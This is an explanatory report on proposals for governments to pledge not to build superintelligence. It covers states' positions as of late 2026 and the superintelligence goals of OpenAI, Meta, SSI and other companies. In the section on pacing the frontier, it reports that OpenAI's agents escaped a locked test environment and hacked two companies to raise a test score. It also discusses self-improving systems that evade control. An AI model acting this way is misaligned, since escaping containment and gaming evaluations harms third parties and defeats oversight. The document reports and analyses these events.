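# Government pledges not to build superintelligence, and the companies trying to build it

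## What a pledge would say, and where governments stand

A government pledge not to build superintelligence is a public promise by a state, alone or with others, that it will neither build superintelligence nor allow anyone else to until people can reliably control it. Campaigners, AI scientists and some lawmakers want states to make this promise. Private companies, rather than states, are doing most of the development that a pledge would cover, and several, including OpenAI, name superintelligence as their goal. A government making the pledge would therefore be promising to stop companies under its jurisdiction from reaching that goal until superintelligence can be reliably controlled.

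Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed every living mathematician at math but could not run a company or win a negotiation would not qualify. Laws, companies and politicians use the word in other senses, which changes what a pledge would cover.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The closest thing to a model text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Apart from a paragraph of context, the Statement is one sentence long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it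 controllable, and when there is also "strong public buy-in".

"Development" is the word that matters most to a company because it covers training a model and using it internally, whereas many existing rules apply only when a company releases a model to outsiders. A rule on development would therefore prohibit a company from training a superintelligence and keeping it in-house, which a rule on release would allow.

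A pledge's control condition is what must be true before the restraint ends. The Statement requires both scientific consensus and public buy-in, so a system that every expert thought controllable would still be prohibited if voters did not want it. The Statement does not say who would certify the consensus or how anyone would measure the buy-in. A government that adopted the wording would have to decide both.

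The Institute released a US poll alongside the Statement. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then the Institute's president, concluded from the second figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, since someone can dislike the lack of rules and still want their country to build superintelligence first. The press release also defines superintelligence more loosely than the Statement, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, so a law using its definition would prohibit more than one using the Statement's.

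The signatories come from an unusually wide political range. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI; Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and five Nobel laureates also signed. Early on, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 32,214 signatures in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Future of Life Institute's page for the Statement gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

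Signatories have played down how much the statement asks for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fits poorly with the word "prohibition", although a prohibition that can be lifted works rather like a licensing rule whose conditions nobody can yet meet. Mowshowitz, who also signed, thinks it would forbid any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence but leave ordinary AI work alone. On that reading, it asks for much less than the Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4.

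Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected to the exit clause. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said "never", but he could not see how existing research would continue in practice under a rule with an "until". He also argued that enforcing it would take a global body with more power than anyone should want. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised, because he had assumed the drafters added the clause to win over people like Ball. Tegmark answered that campaigners were right to call for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour rules are far easier to carry out. He seems to be right, because an inspector can recognise a child at a loom, but there is no agreed test for which training run will produce a superintelligence. The lack of a test would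 make a statute unworkable. It matters less in a declaration of intent, though other states would ask about it.

### Four promises that share a name

People use the word "pledge" for promises that would have very different effects on a private company. No government has issued the sample pledges below.

| Kind of promise | Sample sentence | What it does to a private company |
|---|---|---|
| About the state's own projects | "Our ministries, armed forces and public laboratories will not build superintelligence." | Nothing directly. The company may lose a customer. |
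| Covering everyone under the state's jurisdiction | "We will let nobody under our law develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it." | The company is the target, but the sentence alone does not stop it. The government still needs a law, or a power it already holds. |
| Conditional on other states | "We will hold our companies back for as long as our rivals hold back theirs." | Nothing until the rivals act. After that, a restraint that could end on the day a rival breaks ranks. |
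| A treaty duty | "Each party shall prevent the development of superintelligence by any person under its jurisdiction." | The state owes the duty to other states. The company usually feels it through the national law that carries the treaty out. |

Of these, a government's promise about its own projects is the easiest to make, and it has a precedent. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the Statement, points to Chinese president Xi Jinping's request, at his last meeting with President Biden, for an agreement to keep AI out of both countries' nuclear command systems. Such a promise constrains generals but wouldn't affect an AI company's training plans. A country whose public laboratories build nothing close to the frontier could promise not to build superintelligence in its own projects without giving anything up.

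A rule for everyone under a state's jurisdiction looks more like Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill is a proposal in Congress, not a pledge by the US government.

These kinds of pledge can also be combined. A state might promise to restrain its companies only if a rival does the same, and later write that bargain into a treaty. A company needs to know whether the promise covers private firms and what would trigger it.

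### Where governments stand

No government had made such a pledge, in any of the four forms, by early December 2026. Campaigners were still asking for one in the autumn. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for one in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), published a day later, the Future of Life Institute told governments what was missing from the speeches at that week's UN General Assembly. It asked every country to license AI systems before development as well as before release, and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, singling out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

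The strongest text that a group of governments has signed is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. It says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and it asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text prohibits nothing, and the closest it comes to a pledge is the proposal to convene states, which provides only for a meeting.

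Sources give different counts of the call's backers. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the Finnish-language release, lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed 21 countries and the European Commission. Aguirre's figure of "22 countries" is probably a count of leaders. The first list included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China or the United Kingdom.

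So far as the Call expresses the European Union's position, the EU supports mandatory testing and perhaps a new international body, but not a prohibition. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed it. France was missing from the launch list but signed a second text in November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), together with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain did not sign this text either. Ten companies did, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration first reaffirms a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence". It then commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "including loss of control", and to compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. OpenAI could sign it without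 giving up its goal of building superintelligence, so the declaration falls far short of a pledge not to build it.

### The United States and China

President Trump's statements between September and November 2026 mostly suggest that he would not make a pledge. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). On 22 September, at the UN, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times interpreted this as a sign that he would continue to oppose guardrails (*‘Under human control’*, 2026).

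Five days later, Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. By early November Trump's tone had softened a little. *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. He had named a condition for accepting guardrails but had not yet promised any.

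On 19 November, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Bloomberg, in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

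Reporters disagree about one word of that sentence. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, also has "robust". But Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, report that Trump opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, as does Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). The wording has some bearing on a pledge, because opposing "globalist" regulation would rule out a treaty but leave room for a purely American law, while opposing "robust" regulation would rule out both. The difference matters less, though, because Anadolu's version of the sentence also has him opposing any attempt to control or suppress the technology, which would include a prohibition.

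The term "SI" further complicates any US pledge, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Under that usage, a customer-service chatbot is super intelligence. An American promise "not to build SI" would read as a promise to abolish the AI industry, and an American promise about how to use SI may have nothing to do with the systems that the Statement describes. Any US pledge would therefore need to define the term.

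The two presidents had met twice in 2026 before Shenzhen. Their Beijing talks in May covered AI guardrails but ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Shortly before their Washington summit in September, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI, the subject of *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the summit, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, and Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

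In Shenzhen, Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, whereas China's account repeated that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, without going into a definition. Earlier that day, he had told a room of leaders that he opposed anything to "control" the technology.

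China's phrase is more favourable to restraint, but it is not a pledge either. It sets a standard for AI but does not require anyone to stop building while the standard can't be met. A government that trusted its engineers to meet the standard could repeat the phrase and keep building. Xi's message to the APEC leaders that day was mainly about growth, and he urged them to encourage wider use of AI in industry.

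The most specific claim to come out of the Shenzhen talks was US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement to CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. In his comments, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the rule as applying to the launch of a "major military operation", which would leave many smaller decisions to machines. There is no written text to show which version is right. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) noted that the agreement appeared in none of the statements released after the talks. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side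 had explained how it would work.

Even in its broad version, the promise covers only what two armed forces will do with AI and doesn't restrict what companies build. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

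## The companies that aim to build superintelligence, and their case

OpenAI, Meta and Safe Superintelligence Inc. all say they are building superintelligence. Other companies have the same ambition but use a different word for it, or use the word for something smaller. A pledge binds a government, which would have to stop a company's plan if the company meant to train a system that met the strict definition of superintelligence, covering essentially all cognitive tasks, before people could reliably control it.

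### OpenAI

OpenAI's newest statements are about automating its own research. In September 2026 it said that it had built an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced both targets on a livestream in autumn 2025, so OpenAI met the first on schedule. In November 2026 OpenAI added that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

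An automated AI researcher need not be a superintelligence, since it could be excellent at designing training runs and poor at diplomacy. It matters to a pledge because its job would be to build better AI. OpenAI already scores its models on a "Recursive Self-Improvement Index", which measures how much a model can contribute to building its successors. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't tell from an in-house index how close the company is to a system that needs no people. The newsletter adds that experts see fully autonomous self-improvement as a severe risk to human control, and that the leading developers are racing to achieve it first.

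Zvi Mowshowitz reads the *Statement on Superintelligence* as covering any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. If a pledge covers the same steps, the March 2028 system is the part of OpenAI's plans most likely to fall under it. A government would have to decide that the system is covered before OpenAI switched it on.

In a policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) restated its formal mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. The mission does not mention superintelligence, but OpenAI uses that stronger term in its policy work. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), first published in April, opens with "As we move toward superintelligence". The accompanying proposals define superintelligence as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI".

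OpenAI's definition is stricter than the one a pledge would use in that the humans also get AI help, but looser in that it doesn't specify the range of tasks. A system that beat assisted experts only at mathematics and programming might therefore qualify. OpenAI could announce superintelligence under its own definition while a government truthfully said that nobody had built it under the pledge's definition.

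The April proposals, which included a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labour and perhaps a four-day working week, are policies for living with superintelligence once it exists. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that critics called the package a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The charge has some force, because one might expect a company that foresees upheaval on the scale of the New Deal to ask whether to go ahead. Altman touched on that question three weeks later in *Our principles* (2026), writing that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That sounds like a control condition, but he didn't say who would decide that a problem was solved, or what would happen if a rival kept going.

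OpenAI's plans to buy computing power suggest that it expects to build superintelligence soon. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with the chip maker Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of computing systems, "on the path to deploying superintelligence". A government with a pledge in force would have to intervene in that plan unless OpenAI had first passed whatever test the pledge set.

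### Meta

Meta's newest statement is *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dated 10 August 2026. He predicts that people will be using superintelligence within a few years and argues that everyone should have it. He calls the product "personal superintelligence". Meta set up a division to build it, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025, and a month later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight".

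He never defines the word, and his examples vary widely. His own agent monitors his sleep, coaches his training and plans recipes for baking with his daughter. He promises everyone a tutor with "a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience". He also imagines a superintelligent lawyer for every litigant, and cybersecurity systems that could make most of the world's code verifiably secure.

Most of what Zuckerberg describes does not meet the strict definition of superintelligence, and the recipe planner clearly does not. The tutor would know more subjects than any living person, but many people have doctoral knowledge of a single subject, and a good human teacher might still be better at teaching a bored fourteen-year-old. The lawyer might be better than every human lawyer but useless at physics. An agent that combined all of these could come close to the definition, but the product Zuckerberg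 advertises is a very good assistant, which a government that had pledged not to allow superintelligence could let Meta sell.

Later in the essay, though, Zuckerberg argues that once AI can improve itself, any laboratory that does not give its system substantial computing power for that purpose will fall behind. He therefore wants Meta and other companies to build enough data centres to "allocate enough to recursive self-improvement to remain competitive" while most of the capacity serves ordinary users. He accepts that a self-improving system would be "directing and advancing its own goals", but says this is not harmful in itself so long as the overall balance of power favours people.

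That part of the plan would conflict with a pledge, and in September the Future of Life Institute asked governments to halt almost exactly this work. Since "personal superintelligence" refers to the assistant, a politician could honestly promise to permit personal superintelligence and forbid superintelligence. That promise would allow one part of Meta's plan and forbid another.

Meta also plans to give models away. On the day the essay came out, it released Muse Glimmer as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and promised to open a version of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to *Zuckerberg*, an Axios report based on an interview with him. Neither model is anything like a superintelligence. But if Meta kept releasing open-weight models as they grew stronger, people in other countries could continue training a near-superintelligence after Meta had stopped,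 and no government could recall the copies. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but not for training them.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) works only on building superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. Its latest public statement, a joint announcement with Nvidia on 27 July 2026, describes SSI as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (NVIDIA, 2026). On its website, SSI says it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

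The company has only about 50 employees but has raised billions of dollars. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total at "more than $7 billion", based on PitchBook data. In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, and Gross, then the chief executive, left for Meta.

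The Nvidia deal gives SSI about ten times its previous computing power, but that is still much less than the largest developers have. FutureSearch's central forecast for SSI in 2028 is 0.29 gigawatts, under 3% of the capacity planned in OpenAI's letter of intent with Nvidia. SSI is betting on a research idea that Sutskever calls "worthy of scaling up". A government that looked for dangerous projects only in the biggest data centres might miss SSI.

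Rumours that SSI was about to launch a model spread in late August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, expected its first model by early the following week. It also reported that outside experts thought the model could update its own weights while reading a document, whereas today's models forget new material once a conversation ends. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that by 14 November, 29 months after its founding, the company had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, and put the chance of any before the new year at 5%.

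Sutskever's idea of superintelligence would make a pledge harder to draft. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said he had in mind a system that could learn to do any job, much as a gifted teenager could, rather than one that already knew how to do them all. Such a system might be no better than a graduate trainee at most tasks when its training ended, and better than everyone a few months after starting work. An inspector who tested it at the end of training would conclude that it was not a superintelligence. A pledge that relied on such tests would need to cover what a system could learn, or require testing to continue while the system was in use.

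In the same interview, Sutskever moved away from the company's original plan to release nothing until it had reached superintelligence. He said that even on a direct route to superintelligence, "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan". Marketing AI Institute interpreted the remark as a hedge on that plan.

A law on release would not affect SSI at present, since it releases nothing, but a pledge against development would forbid the only product it plans to make. Sutskever could answer that SSI will build a superintelligence only when it is safe, which is what campaigners want. But the Statement requires "broad scientific consensus", and scientists can't reach one about unpublished work, so SSI could be sincere and even right and still not meet that condition. Nvidia obtained "rare access" to the research before investing, which may have reassured Nvidia but doesn't let other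 scientists assess the work.

### Microsoft, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Alibaba

Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, who at the time also ran its consumer AI business. He calls the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and serve people, often in a single field, with medicine as his main example. A system that diagnosed better than every doctor and did nothing else would fall outside the strict definition of superintelligence, so a pledge would restrict the team only if it went on to build a general system.

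Google DeepMind has usually named AGI as its aim. In 2023 its researchers proposed a scale whose top level is superintelligence, a system that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. Their April 2025 safety paper concentrated on the level below, a system that matches roughly the best 1% of skilled adults. A company that stopped there would not breach a pledge not to build superintelligence, but DeepMind's researchers chose that level as the one to prepare for first and did not propose it as a limit.

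Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, says its mission is to understand the universe. In June 2025 Musk told an audience of young founders that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, would arrive that year or the next. His definition is close to the strict one, and a pledge would cover any attempt to build such AI. His forecast looks too early. When the company launched Grok 4.5 in the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety judged that the model did not appear to match the leading ones overall.

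Anthropic has avoided naming superintelligence as its goal. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives its mission as helping the world pass safely through the transition to "transformative AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and could run as millions of copies at once. Although one copy would not greatly outperform every human at everything, millions working together many times faster than people very well might, and a pledge that relied on tests of single copies would miss this. Amodei wants legislation to slow the most advanced development, which sets Anthropic apart from Meta, but Anthropic's current aim would need the same scrutiny as OpenAI's.

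Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, is more direct than most of its American rivals. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people in all areas. That is close to the strict definition, with self-improvement as the method. China's pledge would bind Alibaba, though an American one would not. If the Chinese government meant its phrase "always under human control" literally, it would have to ask Wu how the superintelligence he describes could satisfy it.

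### Cures and discoveries

The most appealing part of the companies' case is medical. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg writes that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, began funding science to help cure or prevent all diseases this century, and that they now expect this to happen much sooner. Their research organisation, Biohub, has published open models of cells and proteins. He is most persuasive on rare conditions. Few firms will develop a drug for a small number of patients with unusual biology, but a superintelligence could design treatments for individual patients.

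He doesn't work out what this would imply for a pledge. Around 60 million people die every year, most of them from disease. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million people dying who could have been saved. Supporters of a pledge ought to count those people, whom the *Statement on Superintelligence* doesn't mention.

It is much less clear how many of the lives depend on superintelligence. Every medical achievement that Zuckerberg cites came from systems well below that level, and a pledge would not restrict such systems. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, offers them as the alternative, arguing in Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that "controllable AI tools" could bring the scientific breakthroughs without the danger. Zuckerberg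 also asks American regulators to speed up drug testing, and so concedes that invention is only one of the things holding cures back. A better drug designer would not shorten a trial that follows patients for five years.

Delay therefore means going without the cures that only a superintelligence could find. Nobody has a good estimate of that loss, which could be enormous. But a late cure still helps everyone who comes afterwards, whereas people who lost control of a superintelligence might never get it back. This difference favours waiting unless the chance of losing control is very small or the wait is very long. The Statement sets no limit on the wait, which is a fair complaint against it.

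### Who would hold the power

Zuckerberg told Axios that he was more worried about the centralization of power than about "any of the specific risks" that others discuss. Altman describes a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". Both conclude that everyone should have the technology.

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, courts would decide more fairly than they do now, when one side can often afford much better counsel. He applies the same reasoning to business and to cybersecurity, where a lone owner of a superintelligence could break into almost anything, but widespread ownership would let everyone repair their systems. He concludes that restricting capabilities is itself dangerous,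 because anyone still allowed to use them gains power over everyone else.

The lawyer example works because a court gives both sides a turn and has a judge, and biology has no such arrangement. Someone who releases a new pathogen needs to succeed only once, while the defenders may need months to make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg recognises the difficulty and proposes tighter control of the physical materials and faster approval of vaccines. He also says companies should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", but the first such example might be a pandemic. He points out that bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so. That is decent evidence about the small number of people who had the skills, but much weaker evidence about a world in which everyone has an expert adviser.

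Other critics doubt that wide access would spread power. The Decoder noticed that Altman talks about access, rather than a range of competing providers, as the alternative to concentration. OpenAI could supply access to everyone while remaining at the centre. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters for security, but told Chan and Ortutay that Meta alone would benefit if everyone used systems of Meta's design. Customers would benefit from being able to ask a superintelligence anything, but the company that trains it, sets its price and can change it overnight would gain more. Downloadable weights weaken the company's control, so this objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's main products than to Meta's open models.

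Even if Zuckerberg is right about concentration, a pledge would not necessarily make it worse, because a prohibition that worked would leave nobody with a superintelligence. His argument is much stronger against a licensing scheme that allowed three approved companies, or one government laboratory, to go ahead. It is also a good argument against rules that cover only release, since they would encourage what he calls "the most dangerous scenario", in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

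The argument counts against a general prohibition only if the prohibition would fail, leaving superintelligence to whoever cheated, or if enforcing it would take an authority too powerful to trust. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, raised the second objection against the Statement. Both objections are serious, but they concern enforcement and don't show that the world is safer with superintelligence than without it.

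### Whether waiting would achieve anything

Zuckerberg also objects to the purpose of a pledge. In Meta's essay, he writes that most people who want to delay assume that engineers, given enough time, could produce "a single benevolent superintelligence". He thinks this is impossible, because people's values conflict and no system could be benevolent to all of them. If he is right, a pledge to wait until engineers could build such a system would amount to a permanent ban.

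He is probably right about benevolence, but a pledge requires control, which means that people can correct a system or shut it down. That is a separate matter from whose values the system follows. Two obedient systems would both meet the condition even if their owners disagreed about everything. Engineers can also make progress on control without first settling what is good for humanity.

Zuckerberg does say that people must stay in control, and he thinks mass use will achieve this. He reasons that people will not give an agent access to their private affairs unless they trust it, so if billions of people are using personal agents, companies "will have solved alignment". This is the weakest step in the essay, because people often trust things that turn out to be untrustworthy. An agent that behaved well while it was weak might behave differently once it could get away with more. The public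 would also be testing only the agents on its phones, not the system rewriting itself in a Meta data centre.

The remaining safeguard is the balance of power, which Zuckerberg's own figure implies would be hard to keep. He suggests that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If such a system had 10% of the world's computing power and everyone else's agents had the other 90%, it would produce 1,000 units of intelligence to their 90, or about 92% of the total. For people's agents to keep a majority, its share of computing power would have to stay below about 1%. Zuckerberg recognises the danger and says that people must direct most of the intelligence, but his remedy is to build more data centres and reserve most of them for users. That controls the share of electricity, but it would control the share of intelligence only if companies passed each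 gain in efficiency to everyone's agents almost at once and the self-improving system disclosed what it had found.

Aguirre replied by asking what made Meta think that "they — or anyone — could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He pointed to at least three recent occasions on which AI models, one of them Meta's, had hacked other companies. Those incidents do not prove that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, but they count against Zuckerberg's plan in particular. It relies on agents that serve their owners and keep one another in check, and the agents available in August did not reliably stay within the limits their makers had set. If a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour, Zuckerberg's plan is for the companies to "coordinate and adjust", but they might notice the signs too late if the system is much cleverer than its makers.

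### Slowing down "even by a month"

The remaining argument is about rivals, mainly China. Zuckerberg warns that any policy slowing American model releases, "even by a month", could endanger American leadership "while letting foreign models race ahead". He reasons that competitors copy each innovation within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable. If that is true, a country that pledged alone could quickly lose its lead, and the first superintelligence might belong to a government with less respect for individual freedom. But he concedes that American companies may sometimes be far enough ahead that taking extra time on safety is the better choice. His other proposals are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a month's delay could be so damaging. He wants American companies to publish open models, which foreign laboratories can download, and he defends distillation, the training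 of one model on another's outputs, which the Trump administration has promised to stop Chinese companies doing with American models. The argument is strongest against a pledge that one country makes alone and keeps whatever its rivals do, and much weaker against a conditional pledge, provided each side could tell whether the other was complying.

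## The view that companies can pace themselves with government help

Zuckerberg warns that a month's delay could endanger American leadership. Several of his competitors say they would accept a longer delay if everyone else had to accept it too. They think companies should keep building advanced AI but may soon need to slow down, and that doing so alone is too risky for any company. They want governments to help them agree on a pace and to check that nobody is cheating.

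These requests followed three alarming disclosures, which Axios describes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said he had felt that breach "viscerally". He paused training, and later said the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to harden its defences.

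### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. In the table below, two companies each choose whether to slow down. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is a better result for that company.

| | Company B slows down | Company B keeps racing |
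|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Company A keeps racing** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore races in either case. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down.

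A government can change these payoffs by penalizing companies that race. Suppose the penalty is 2 points. A now gets 2 points for racing if B slows and 0 if B races, while slowing still gets it 3 and 1, so A slows down whatever B does. This works only if the government catches companies that race. If it catches one in four, the expected penalty is half a point and racing is again the better choice; the penalty would have to exceed 4 points to deter it. That is why the companies ask for help with verification as well as for rules. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds every company to the same rules at the same time.

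The companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Some of their leaders' statements imply that they would prefer a safe slowdown by everyone to winning the race alone. If they really do, a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company and winning alone is worth 3, so a company that trusts its rivals to slow down will want to slow down too. Such companies need reliable information about one another and hardly need penalties. But a single company that would still rather win alone is enough to restart the race, so a scheme without penalties depends on every company near the frontier being sincere.

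Companies also face the same choice repeatedly, which normally encourages cooperation, because a company that cheats this year can expect its rivals to stop cooperating next year. Recursive self-improvement weakens that deterrent, because a company that expects its next model to build all the later ones may think it has to win only once.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes an opposing force he calls the "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says that after a few such messages the other companies take much more interest in the practice. This plausibly explains how cheap or popular safeguards spread, but it works less well for slowing down, because a talented researcher may admire a company for waiting and still want to work where the strongest models are.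 Amodei concedes that his strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up everyone else.

### The July letter and the September call

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day, according to Nolan, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies had signed it. Signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Less than two weeks later, Meta's chief executive published his essay against delay.

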